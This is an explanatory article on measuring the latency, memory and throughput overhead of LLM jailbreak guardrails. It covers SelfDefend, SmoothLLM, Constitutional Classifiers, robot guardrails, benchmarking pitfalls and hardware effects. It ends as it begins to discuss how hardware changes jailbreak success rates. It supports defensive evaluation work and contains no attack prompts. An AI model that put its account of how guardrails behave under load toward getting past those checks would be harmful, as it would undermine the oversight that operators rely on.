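Latency and throughput differ because a machine can process many requests together. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a batch of 100 inputs that takes one second. The throughput is 100 inputs per second, but the latency is one second.

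Two of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested show why one measure of overhead isn't enough. SelfDefend runs a second model alongside the chatbot, which adds hardly any delay but uses computing capacity on every request. SmoothLLM needs no extra memory, but it makes the chatbot answer several altered copies of each prompt. SelfDefend would therefore appear to have almost no overhead in a paper that reported only delay, as would SmoothLLM in one that reported only memory.

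Van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security*, list this kind of omission among 22 flaws in how researchers test security software. They point out that programmers can often trade memory for speed, so a defence that looks fast may simply be using more memory.

### Why fewer operations can take longer

Researchers like to count arithmetic operations because the count is the same on every machine. But two papers may count differently. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to train models with less compute, notes that the usual unit has no formal, universal definition. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while others count them as one.

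A correct count of arithmetic operations can also be a poor guide to running time. Dehghani and colleagues explain that it ignores which steps must run in order and how long the machine spends fetching numbers from memory. For example, a language model does roughly as much arithmetic to read 1,000 tokens as to write 1,000. It can read them all at once, but it has to write them one at a time, and it normally fetches its parameters from memory again for each one. A guardrail that reads a prompt and gives a one-word verdict can therefore be much faster than one that writes out its reasoning, even if both do the same amount of arithmetic.

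Software also adds time that the count leaves out. In *The Framework Tax*, Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) timed several models on graphics processors (GPUs). The main processor runs the machine-learning software and sends calculations to the GPU as a series of small jobs. Sending each job takes roughly the same time, however much arithmetic it contains. If the GPU finishes each job before the next one arrives, the total time depends on the number of jobs, and doing less arithmetic in each job saves no time.

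They saw this with BERT, a language model often used to classify text. Widening its layers increased the arithmetic but took no extra time on small batches. Adding layers slowed it down, because each layer adds jobs to send. Another model, Funnel Transformer, needs fewer operations than BERT but was slower. Many guardrails are small classifiers that check one prompt at a time, which is the setting where this fixed delay matters most.

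#### A defence that reports computation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the overhead of Anthropic's newer classifiers in computation instead of seconds. The overhead is 150.0% for a single classifier, 27.8% for a two-stage version and 3.5% for the production system. These are percentages of the computation used by the previous generation of classifiers, not by the chatbot. If the previous generation is the 2025 system, which added 23.7% to the chatbot's computation, then the production system adds about 0.8%. That fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's announcement. A reader who took 3.5% as the increase over an undefended chatbot would overestimate the overhead about fourfold.

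Computation is a sensible unit for a company that pays for a large stock of machines, but it says little about how long anyone waits. It also depends on the traffic, because only suspicious conversations go on to the production system's heavier classifier. If the light check on every conversation costs $c_1$, the heavier one costs $c_2$ and a share $p$ of conversations reaches it, the average cost is

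$$c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

In a hypothetical example, a defence adds 1% to the chatbot's own computation for every conversation and a further 50% for those that look suspicious. Its average overhead is 2% when one conversation in fifty looks suspicious, and 26% during a wave of attacks that makes half of them look suspicious.

### The same filter at 20% and at 2%

Relative overhead is the added time divided by the time that the undefended system takes:

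$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{defended}} - T_{\text{undefended}}}{T_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

A filter that adds 60 milliseconds has an overhead of 20% on a reply that takes 300 milliseconds and 2% on a reply that takes 3 seconds. Authors could therefore lower the percentage by testing with longer replies or a slower chatbot. Van der Kouwe and colleagues note that a slow baseline tends to make overhead look smaller, and ask authors to report absolute times as well as percentages.

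Reporting only seconds doesn't solve the problem, because some overheads grow with the reply. An output filter has more to read in a longer reply, and a defence that runs the chatbot several times may multiply the whole response time. Testing short and long replies separates the fixed part of the overhead from the part that grows. Suppose a defence adds 0.10 seconds to a reply that takes 0.3 seconds and 0.37 seconds to one that takes 3 seconds. If the added time rises linearly with the original time, the defence adds a fixed 0.07 seconds plus 10% of the original time. Readers could then work out the overhead for the reply lengths they expect.

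The baseline should normally be the original system with its default settings and no defence. Van der Kouwe and colleagues warn against building part of what the defence needs into the baseline. In the earlier example, the output filter held back the text until the reply was complete. If the evaluators made the undefended chatbot do the same, they would report a wait of 3.06 seconds against 3 seconds, and readers wouldn't learn that users originally started reading after 0.2 seconds.

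### Harmless requests and attacks

Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the difference between two mean response times:

$$\text{extra delay} = T_{\text{guardrail + model}} - T_{\text{model}}.$$

On harmless prompts, most of their guardrails added no more than about half a second. They describe GuardReasoner (Pre) and GradientCuff as the slowest. However, the scores in their overall ranking use only the harmless prompts that look toxic, and in those scores GuardReasoner (Post), the version that checks replies, has the longest delay. The choice of harmless prompts may therefore affect which guardrail looks slowest.

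On attack prompts, most of the input filters added almost no delay, and some reduced the total time, because blocking a prompt saves the time the chatbot would have spent answering it. An output filter can't save this time, since it has to wait for the reply. Detection models used in both positions always caused more delay as output filters.

Mixing the two kinds of traffic can make a filter look as if it speeds up the system. Take a filter that needs 60 milliseconds and blocks 80% of attacks but no harmless requests, in front of a chatbot that always takes 3 seconds to reply. Harmless requests take 0.06 seconds longer. Attacks take 0.66 seconds on average, which is 2.34 seconds less than before. If one request in ten is an attack, the overall extra delay is

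$$0.9 \times 0.06 - 0.1 \times 2.34 = -0.18 \text{ seconds}.$$

A paper that reported only this figure would suggest that the filter saves time, although every harmless user waits longer. (The saving would be smaller for a chatbot that already gives attackers a short refusal.)

Van der Kouwe and colleagues treat a large negative overhead as a possible sign of a badly designed experiment and ask authors to explain it. When an input filter is tested on attack traffic, early blocking is a good explanation. On harmless traffic, a negative overhead suggests either measurement noise or a filter that wrongly blocks requests.

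#### Guardrails for robots

The same issues come up in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author. It used a simulated household to test guardrails for robots that plan their actions with a language model. Its latency ratio is the mean time per task with the guardrail divided by the mean time without it, so 1.0 means no overhead.

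The table gives results for robots that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner. The ranges for blocked attacks cover the five attacks in the test. The last column is the guardrail's running time per safe task, excluding planner and simulator time.

| Guardrail | When it checks | Ratio on safe tasks | Ratio on blocked attacks | Own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, text only | Before planning | 0.96–1.15* | 0.02–0.06 | 0.12–0.60 s* |
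| Llama Guard, text only | After planning | 0.96–1.15* | 0.30–0.88 | 0.12–0.60 s* |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 1.03 | 0.51–1.15 | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard | After planning | 2.77 | Up to 3.81 | 7.59 s |
| RoboSafe | Before each action | 4.45 | 0.86–2.61 | 22.81 s |

*Range over eight versions of Llama Guard and a similar classifier, EMBGuard.

AgentSpec's own checks take almost no time, but an attack it blocks can last as long as an unguarded task because the robot has already finished planning and carried out some of its actions when AgentSpec intervenes. RoboGuard can take longer still because it sends a rejected plan back to the planner for another try. An operator who wants to stop attacks quickly therefore needs the ratio for blocked attacks, while one who wants to know the overhead of running the guardrail would look at the guardrail's own running time.

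The ratios for safe tasks are hard to interpret because they include tasks that the guardrail wrongly blocked. Suppose a guardrail adds 10% to the time taken by tasks it allows, but wrongly blocks 20% of safe tasks after only 5% of their normal time. Its ratio would be $0.8 \times 1.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.89$, which looks like a speed-up. This effect may partly explain the lowest published ratio, 0.96, for the version of EMBGuard that reads text before planning, though such a small difference from 1 could also be noise. RoboSafe wrongly intercepted 91% of safe tasks, and the robot completed only 11% of all safe tasks, so its ratio of 4.45 mostly describes tasks that the robot didn't complete. A separate ratio for completed tasks would also be useful if it compared the same tasks with and without the guardrail.

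The ratios also depend on how fast the simulated robot was. Comparing them with the time the slower guardrails themselves took suggests that an unguarded task lasted between four and seven seconds. MADRA, a guardrail in which several models debate each instruction, had a ratio of 2.67, and its debate took 9.72 seconds per task. If a physical robot needed two minutes for a task, the same debate would give a ratio of about 1.08.

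### Mistakes in the percentages

Suppose a defence raises the running time of a program from 5 seconds to 20. Van der Kouwe and colleagues warn against calling this a 75% slowdown, from the calculation $1 - 5/20$. The correct figure is $20/5 - 1$, or 300%. The 75% is the loss of throughput if the machine does one job at a time, since it now finishes a quarter as many jobs per hour. For a machine that is fully busy both before and after, a throughput loss of $x$ converts to a time overhead of

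$$\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A throughput loss of 20% is therefore a 25% overhead, and a loss of 50% is a 100% overhead. The difference between the two figures is small for defences that slow the system slightly and very large for those that slow it greatly.

The conversion fails when the machine has spare capacity. If a server uses 10% of its processor and a defence triples the work for each request, the load rises to 30%, but the server still handles every request that arrives, so the throughput loss is zero. The true overhead is 200%, which the operator will notice when traffic grows. Van der Kouwe and colleagues regard this as one of the more serious flaws in their catalogue because it almost always makes the overhead look smaller than it is. They advise testers to send enough simultaneous requests to keep the machine fully loaded, or to report the processor load with and without the defence.

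If one defence has an overhead of 10% and another has 20%, the second has twice the overhead. Describing this as "10% more overhead" makes the difference sound minor.

#### Delays too small to see

Many papers also leave out any measure of variation, such as a standard deviation. This matters a good deal for chatbots because their replies vary in length. Suppose response times have a standard deviation of one second, and a team times 100 independent replies with a filter and 100 without. The standard error of the difference is about 0.14 seconds, which is too large to reliably detect a delay of 0.06 seconds. Reducing it to 0.02 seconds would take about 5,000 replies in each group. Timing the filter separately, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did for their guardrails, would be easier.

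Some authors call an overhead negligible because it is smaller than the standard deviation. Van der Kouwe and colleagues object that a large standard deviation more likely points to a problem with the experiment. They recommend reducing the measurement error, or giving a confidence interval if that isn't feasible.

When variation in overhead is a real property of the defence, a mean can hide it. If a two-stage guardrail delays 2% of users by two seconds and does not delay the rest, the mean delay is 0.04 seconds, which no user experiences.

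### Averaging ratios

Many authors who test a defence on several workloads take the arithmetic mean of the ratios to get a single overhead figure, but this can give contradictory results. Suppose defence B takes twice as long as defence A on short conversations and half as long on long ones. With A as the baseline, B's ratios are 2.0 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. With B as the baseline, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2.0, and their mean is also 1.25, so A looks 25% slower.

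The geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ ratios, avoids the contradiction. Here it is

$$\sqrt{2.0 \times 0.5} = 1,$$

whichever defence is the baseline. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended it for this reason, and van der Kouwe and colleagues consider it the only appropriate average for overhead ratios. It has to be a mean of the ratios, not of the percentages. For overheads of 0% and 50%, the ratios are 1.0 and 1.5 and their geometric mean is about 1.22, whereas the geometric mean of the two percentages would be zero.

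Choosing the arithmetic mean over the geometric mean often makes little difference. Van der Kouwe and colleagues recalculated the averages in eight papers that should have used the geometric mean. In four of them, the two means were within 1% of each other. The arithmetic mean was 2% to 16% higher in three others and more than twice as high in the eighth. The gap was widest where the overheads were large.

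#### The objection from total time

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argued that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track how long the work takes. One of his examples has three computers that each run the same two programs:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
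| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 s | 31.6 s | 20 s |

(Smith gives the geometric means as speeds; they are converted to times in the table.) The first two computers have the same geometric mean, although one takes nine times as long as the other to finish the work.

Smith's remedy is to add up the times first and calculate the ratio afterwards. According to Smith, Fleming and Wallace also accept adding up raw times, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do with ratios. Applied to the 60-millisecond filter, the three methods give quite different answers for one short reply and one long one:

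| Method | Calculation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | $(1.20 + 1.02)/2$ | 11.0% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | $\sqrt{1.20 \times 1.02}$ | 10.6% |
| Ratio of the total times | $(0.36 + 3.06)/(0.30 + 3.00)$ | 3.6% |

The total gives the right overhead for an operator who handles equal numbers of short and long replies. With ten short replies for every long one, the total time rises from 6 seconds to 6.66, an overhead of 11%, which is the same as the arithmetic mean. They match because the undefended system spends 3 seconds on each kind of reply. The arithmetic mean of the ratios always equals the proportional rise in total time when the undefended system splits its time equally between the workloads.

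This also explains the apparent contradiction between A and B. The first 1.25 is correct for a mix of conversations in which A would spend equal time on short and long ones, and the second is correct for a mix in which B would. These mixes are different, so both results can be true.

Papers about defences usually have an obvious baseline, the undefended system, so the geometric mean's main advantage, that its rankings don't depend on the choice of baseline, matters less than it does when researchers compare computers. The total time for a stated mix of requests is more useful to an operator. If the authors don't know the mix, they can report the time for each workload so readers can apply their own mix. The geometric mean is still reasonable for comparing two defences when only their published ratios are available, but it won't predict how much longer the machines will be busy.

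## Why overhead figures change with hardware and software

When an operator moves a guarded chatbot to a new server, the chatbot and its filter usually both get faster, but often by different amounts. The overhead can then change, both in seconds and as a percentage, even though the defence itself has not changed.

### Where the time goes

Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, split a request into three periods:

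1. The request waits in a queue until the server has room for it.
2. The GPU reads the prompt. Because it works on all the tokens at once, its speed at arithmetic sets the pace.
3. The GPU writes the reply. Because it fetches the model's parameters again for every token, the pace depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data.

Sending jobs from the main processor (CPU) to the GPU adds time to both reading and writing. Agrawal and colleagues cite measurements in which CPU work made up more than half of the latency.

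A filter also reads its input and then writes its output, but it divides its time between the two differently. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) answers "allow" or "block" with a single token, so it spends nearly all its time reading, while the chatbot behind it may write hundreds of tokens.

### A minimum time per token

A model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit form occupies 14 GB, because each parameter takes 2 bytes. If it serves one user at a time, it can't generate a token faster than the GPU can read those 14 GB from memory.

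Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the data-sheet bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100 GPU as 3,350 GB per second. For the next generation, NVIDIA lists 64 TB per second for a server with eight B200 GPUs, which is 8,000 GB per second each. The minimum times are

$$\text{H100: } \frac{14}{3350} \approx 4.2 \text{ ms}, \qquad \text{B200: } \frac{14}{8000} = 1.75 \text{ ms}.$$

The ceiling therefore rises from about 240 tokens per second to about 570. Bandwidth also differs within a generation. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100, which is from the same generation.

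Real systems run slower than this limit, and fast GPUs fall further short of it. Chen timed a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, with one user and a conversation of 2,048 tokens. The L4, which has a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second, reached 81% of the speed its memory allows, but the H100 reached only 27%. The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, yet the H100 generated tokens only about four times as fast.

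Chen gives the same explanation that Fernandez and colleagues gave for small batches, which is that the GPU finishes each job before the CPU sends the next. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of jobs and replays it without the CPU sending each one. It made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. This partly supports the explanation, but the H100's time per token fell only from about 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, and the minimum for this model is below 5, so most of the gap must have another cause.

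### When the percentage survives a new GPU

Suppose a new GPU makes the chatbot $s_m$ times as fast and the filter $s_f$ times as fast. If the two run one after the other, then

$$\text{new overhead} = \text{old overhead} \times \frac{s_m}{s_f}.$$

The overhead percentage stays roughly the same if the chatbot and the filter are limited by the same resource. The clearest case is a defence that makes the chatbot write several replies in turn, because the extra work is the same kind as the original.

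A better GPU does not speed up some filters, such as a word list that runs on the CPU or a call to another company's server. If such a filter takes 10 milliseconds and the chatbot takes 200, the overhead is 5%. On a GPU that makes the chatbot twice as fast, the filter still takes 10 milliseconds, so the overhead rises to 10%.

The GPU can change a filter's overhead because many filters mostly process input while the chatbot mostly generates text, and a faster GPU may not speed up both equally. According to *Hetis* (2025), NVIDIA's A100 is 1.47 times as fast as the RTX 3090, a gaming card, at generating tokens, but 2.45 times as fast at processing prompts. Such a filter with an overhead of 5% on the RTX 3090 would have an overhead of about 3% on the A100.

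Changing the GPU can even change which of two defences is faster. Suppose one filter takes 10 milliseconds on the CPU and another takes 15 milliseconds to read a prompt on the RTX 3090. On the A100, the second filter would take only about 6 milliseconds and would be the faster one.

The CPU also affects overhead, especially for small filters. *TaxBreak* (2026) compares an H100 machine with an H200 machine that had a newer CPU but a lower GPU clock speed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the H200 machine's CPU spent 29% less time issuing work during token generation and 14% less during prompt processing.

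### Different software on the same GPU

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) timed five inference engines and the general-purpose library transformers on one H100 GPU. They used the same models at the same precision and sent one school maths problem at a time.

| Software | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens per second | Llama 3.1 8B: first token | Qwen3 30B: tokens per second | Qwen3 30B: first token |
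|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 76 | 27 ms | 12 | 548 ms |
| llama.cpp | 102 | 26 ms | 94 | 159 ms |
| Ollama | 100 | 112 ms | 101 | 121 ms |
| vLLM | 107 | 21 ms | 127 | 35 ms |
| SGLang | 109 | 23 ms | 137 | 38 ms |
| LMDeploy | 113 | 21 ms | 132 | 32 ms |

The fastest engine generated 1.5 times as many tokens per second as transformers with Llama and 11 times as many with Qwen. At these speeds, a 200-token reply from Qwen takes about 16 seconds in transformers and 1.5 seconds in SGLang. A filter that adds 60 milliseconds would have an overhead of 0.4% in a paper that used transformers and 4% in one that used SGLang.

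Throughput is also a poor guide to how fast a filter will run. If the filter's verdict is a single token, only the time to produce that token matters. When running Llama, Ollama generated tokens almost as fast as vLLM but took five times as long to produce the first one.

Pape and colleagues offer these figures as context rather than a full speed test, because speed also depends on load and tuning. They fixed the version of each engine (vLLM 0.10.2, for example), and another version could give different times. Tuning can also matter for filters. In *Persona Guardrail*, replacing general-purpose serving software with a set-up designed for the guard cut the time per call by about 30%.

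#### Numerical precision

Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data to fetch to about a quarter, but the time saved depends on the software that unpacks it. On the L4, Chen's model took 62.3 milliseconds per token in 16-bit form and 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds in three 4-bit versions. A chatbot described only as running "in 4-bit" could therefore be barely faster than its 16-bit version or 3.6 times as fast. If the filter stays in 16-bit form, its percentage overhead will rise by about the same factor as the chatbot's speed.

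#### Batch size and load

A GPU that writes replies to 50 users together can fetch each parameter once for all of them. This helps some programs more than others, so it also changes their relative speeds. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a guardrail that reasons in its internal states instead of in written text. On an H100, when each guardrail handled one prompt at a time, LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as the guardrail it learned from. With 50 prompts at a time, it was 10.9 times as fast.

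LR-Guard averaged 61 milliseconds per prompt in batches of 50, but this figure reflects throughput, not latency. A whole batch took about 3 seconds, so a user whose prompt was in it could have waited that long.

Load matters because of the queue. For a server that handles one request at a time, with random arrivals and random processing times, the mean time from arrival to completion is

$$\frac{S}{1-\lambda S},$$

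where $S$ is the mean processing time and $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals per second. Suppose processing takes 1 second and a defence raises it to 1.1. With one request every five seconds, the mean time rises from 1.25 to 1.41 seconds, an overhead of 13%. With four requests every five seconds, it rises from 5 to 9.2 seconds, an overhead of 83%. Chatbot servers handle many requests together, so their figures will differ, but a defence always costs more waiting time on a server that is nearly full.

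The guard in *Persona Guardrail* seems to have been far from that point. Its median time rose only from 19 to 25 milliseconds as the load went from 5 to 50 requests per second.

#### Caching and compilation

Guards often put the same long instructions in front of every prompt. An engine with prefix caching processes these instructions once and keeps the result, so for each new request it only has to process the new text. *Persona Guardrail* relies on this to keep its guard fast. But if a tester sends the same prompts repeatedly, the engine may cache those too, and the tester will then report a shorter delay than real users get with their own prompts.

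Some software compiles a model by merging or recording the GPU's jobs in advance, so that the CPU has less to do. Authors who compile the chatbot but not the filter will report a larger overhead for the filter than if they compiled both.

#### Sharing a GPU, and sharing its memory

A filter may run on the chatbot's GPU, on a separate GPU, or inside the chatbot's own calculations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports times for two of these arrangements on an RTX 3090. Separate safety models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals, took 26 milliseconds when it needed its own run of the model and 4 milliseconds when it used calculations the chatbot was already doing.

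As with SelfDefend, running a filter alongside the chatbot can remove the delay, but it still uses extra computing resources. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports this for chatbots that work on encrypted text, which is slow and takes a lot of memory. The guardrails ran on a second GPU and always finished before the chatbot had written its 200 tokens, so users waited no longer. But running Llama Guard separately required about 140 GiB of additional memory. Packing it into the same calculations as the chatbot avoided this, but halved the number of requests the system could handle together from sixteen to eight.

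Memory readings can be misleading in ordinary systems too. Engines such as vLLM reserve a fixed share of the GPU's memory when they start. If that share is 95% of 80 GB, a monitoring tool will show about 76 GB whether or not that memory includes a filter. The filter leaves less memory for the engine's cache of current conversations, so the machine can serve fewer users at once.

The number of conversations a filter displaces from memory depends on the chatbot. By Chen's figures, a conversation of about 8,000 tokens takes up 1.07 GB with Mistral-7B and 0.47 GB with Qwen-2.5-7B. A 16 GB filter would therefore displace about 15 such conversations with Mistral or 34 with Qwen. *PGuard* (2026) accounts for memory well, because it gives the guarded and unguarded systems the same reserved share and reports the guard's own memory separately (0.03 to 0.41 GiB per GPU for its parameters).

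### Errors in the timing

The CPU sends a job to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. A timer that stops when the CPU has sent the last job can therefore miss most of the work. *ADTGuard* (2026) avoids this when timing a filter that checks every token as the chatbot writes it. Its timer runs until the GPU has finished the final check and the CPU has received the results. Both systems in each comparison also produce exactly the same reply, so differences in reply length don't affect the measured overhead. The filter added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, excluding steps the paper lists, such as network communication.

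Including more steps in the timing, or choosing a different summary, gives a different figure for the same filter. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports four on one GPU:

| What the figure describes | Time |
|---|---|
| Sum of the filter's two main components | 38 ms |
| Median for the whole process | 41 ms |
| Mean for the whole process | 53 ms |
| 99th percentile for the whole process | 326 ms |

One request in a hundred took at least eight times as long as the median of 38 milliseconds. A paper that reported only the median would be accurate, but few readers would guess that some users wait a third of a second.

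*Reflex-Guard* leaves ten warm-up requests out of the component times. The first requests after startup are often slow because the software is still reserving memory or compiling. If one of ten timed requests takes 2 seconds for this reason and the others take 40 milliseconds each, the mean is 236 milliseconds.

Dividing the total response time by the number of tokens can hide a long wait before the first token. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two users who both wait 10 seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. One gets 10 tokens and the other 1,000, so their times per token are 1.02 and 0.03 seconds. Similarly, a filter that delays the start of a reply by half a second adds 5 milliseconds per token to a reply of 100 tokens and 0.5 milliseconds per token to one of 1,000.

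#### Too few runs

*Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) repeats each test of a large model five times on a machine with four GPUs. The speed varied by 1% to 18% between runs, depending on the workload. In several workloads, the last two runs were about a quarter slower than the first three. A team that tested the undefended system in the first three runs and the defended one in the last two would report an overhead of about 33%, even if the defence added none.

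*PGuard* controls for this by running the guarded and unguarded systems in pairs on the same machine and alternating their order over four rounds. Throughput fell by at most 1.73% with one version of the guard and 2.26% with another. Four rounds are probably too few to show which version is faster, but alternating the order makes it much more believable that both losses are small.

#### Heat, power and two "identical" GPUs

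GPUs lower their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits, and chips of the same model differ in how soon they do so. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, 2022) timed the same work on more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Within a centre, speed varied by 8% on average, and some GPUs took 1.5 times as long as the median one. The variation was 22% for training an image classifier, which is heavy on arithmetic, and only 1% for a task that mostly waits for memory. If chatbots follow the same pattern, the speed of a filter that reads text will vary more between GPUs than the speed of a model that writes it.

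Newer GPUs still have this problem. *PRISM* (2025), which covers four NVIDIA models from the V100 to the H200, reports variation of 1.6% to 14% between GPUs of the same model and 1% to 6.5% over time on a single GPU. *GEM* (2026) finds that GPUs in the same machine differ more with larger batches, which use more power and produce more heat. Earlier work had found little variation over time on a single GPU, but *PACER* (2026) reports that language models cause a good deal, because their demands change faster than the power controls can follow. An overhead of 2% therefore means little if the defended and undefended systems ran on different GPUs, even in the same machine.

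#### Details that shouldn't matter

More runs don't remove an error that is the same in every run. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) changed the total size of the environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to every program, and the order in which the build process joined a program's compiled files. Most researchers would never think to report these details, but both change where a program's code and data sit in memory.

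They then measured how much a standard set of compiler optimisations helped. For one program, the speed-up ranged from 0.92 (a slowdown) to 1.10 depending only on the order of the files, and each result was repeatable. None of the 133 papers they surveyed had dealt adequately with this kind of bias. They propose repeating the whole test in many randomly varied set-ups and averaging the results.

Mytkowicz and colleagues tested ordinary programs on CPUs, so the size of the effect for a filter on a GPU is unknown. Their result is still a good reason to doubt an overhead of 1% or 2% measured on a single set-up, even when its margin of error is narrow.

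### The sequential isolation protocol

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Sequential Isolation Methodology, a test procedure meant to give repeatable results. The tester restarts the server for each prompt length and runs the tests one after another, with ten seconds between them. Each test begins with a 30-second warm-up that is excluded from the results. Within each test, many simulated users still send requests at once.

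The tests used one A100 with vLLM and covered three models, six prompt lengths and eight levels of load from 5 to 1,000 users. Each of the 144 configurations was run five times. Repeatability was measured as the standard deviation of the five runs' median times to first token, as a percentage of their mean. It averaged 15.2% in the least controlled procedure, 10.8% and 8.3% in two intermediate ones, and 2.2% in the final one, where it was below 3% for 113 of the 144 configurations.

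If a defence paper ran each system five times, cutting the variation from 15.2% to 2.2% would reduce the margin of error on the overhead from roughly 22 percentage points to roughly 3. That would be enough to detect an overhead of 5%, but not to reliably detect one of 2%.

Olympio and colleagues say that they can't tell which of their controls made the results repeatable, because they added them cumulatively and didn't log clock speeds, power or the cache. The missing cache records are a particular problem because the engine had probably cached many of the prompts. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, the median time to first token was between about 90 and 750 milliseconds. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second, so it should need at least 1.5 seconds to read that many tokens with a model of this size. If the prompts were cached, the results were repeatable partly because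 the protocol reused prompts, and a filter tested this way could look faster than it would be with new prompts.

Their results also show how sharply latency can rise with load. Across all the models and prompt lengths, the median time to first token was 91 milliseconds with 200 users and 12,068 milliseconds with 500. A filter that adds 60 milliseconds would have an overhead of 66% on the first figure and 0.5% on the second. If the filter also used capacity on the same GPU, the jump in latency might happen with fewer users, which would be much worse than either percentage suggests.

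### Latencies from other papers

Islam and colleagues tabulated the published times for other guardrails that reason without writing text, to compare them with LR-Guard. The table gives some of their rows. The last column is calculated from the two before it, except for LR-Guard's value, which Islam and colleagues measured.

| Guardrail | GPU | Batch size | Time per prompt | Speed-up over its baseline | Baseline's time |
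|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard-8B | H100 | Not given | 342 ms | 12.9 | 4.4 s |
| LatentGuard-8B | Not reported | 8 | 89 ms | 8.9 | 0.8 s |
| LPG-4B | A100 | 1 | 748 ms | 11.2 | 8.4 s |
| LR-Guard | H100 | 1 | 70 ms | 133.1 | 9.4 s |
| LR-Guard | H100 | 50 | 25 ms | 22.6 | 0.6 s |

(LR-Guard's times here cover only its verdict. The speed-ups of 19.4 and 10.9 given earlier include an explanation.)

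They warn that the times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, batch sizes and test settings differ, and they compare speed-ups instead. But the speed-ups aren't directly comparable either, because LR-Guard's falls from 133 to 23 when only the batch size changes, and each of the other guardrails has a different baseline. The speed-up of 133 is partly due to how slowly the baseline writes out its reasoning for one prompt at a time.

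*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) takes the times of several rivals from other papers and calls the comparison fair because all the systems ran on an H100. In July, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which shares authors with the earlier paper, declined to compare its times on one H100 with those of a study that had used eight A100s and vLLM. This caution is justified even when the GPU is the same, since Pape and colleagues found a fivefold difference in the time to first token between engines on one H100.

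### What each remedy fixes

Reporting overhead as a ratio instead of in seconds removes the machine's speed from the comparison, provided that the same resource limits the speed of both the filter and the chatbot. Ratios work well for defences that repeat the chatbot's computation. For a filter that runs on the CPU, or one that runs while the chatbot generates its response, the ratio depends on the machine. A slow inference engine can also make any filter's overhead look small.

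If all researchers used the same GPU model, comparisons would no longer mix GPU generations, but the engine, batch size, load and prompts could still differ. Agreeing on those too would make overhead figures more comparable. Even then, a difference of less than about 10% between two laboratories could come from variation between individual GPUs of that model.

Token counts are the easiest overhead figures to apply to a different machine. Suppose a paper reports that its guard is the size of Llama 3.1 8B and writes 100 tokens for each prompt. A reader can use the measurements of Pape and colleagues to estimate a delay of about 0.9 seconds with vLLM and 1.3 seconds with transformers, if the prompts are about as short as theirs. The estimate leaves out queues and the CPU's other work. The reader also needs to know the guard's size, because two guards with the same token count may have very different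 sizes.

Rerunning the rival defences on one machine, with one engine and the same prompts, removes the most differences between measurements. However, authors know their own system best and may leave a rival on its default settings, a problem Agrawal and colleagues found in papers about inference engines. They also praise one paper for measuring what contributed to its speedup. Its system had 1.91 times the throughput of its rivals, but the new idea contributed only 16%, and most of the rest came from general engineering. A defence paper that reruns its rivals should therefore say how it tuned each one. The results also apply only to the machine tested, so authors should ideally repeat the test on a second GPU with a different balance between arithmetic and memory.

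Readers can still rely on very large differences without a rerun. The guardrail that LR-Guard learned from takes 9.8 seconds per prompt on an H100, and a small classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* takes 8 milliseconds. That is more than a thousandfold difference, far larger than any measured between engines or GPUs. A twofold difference, such as that between the invented defences A (0.05 seconds) and C (0.10 seconds), could easily come from the software alone.

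## How hardware and software change success rates

A different machine or inference engine can also change whether an attack works, even if the model's parameters and the prompt stay the same. The output depends on how the machine adds and rounds numbers, and on default engine settings that testers may not know about.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Computers store most numbers approximately, so the result of an addition can depend on the order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number after 1 in BF16 is 1.0078, and anything in between rounds to one or the other. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives

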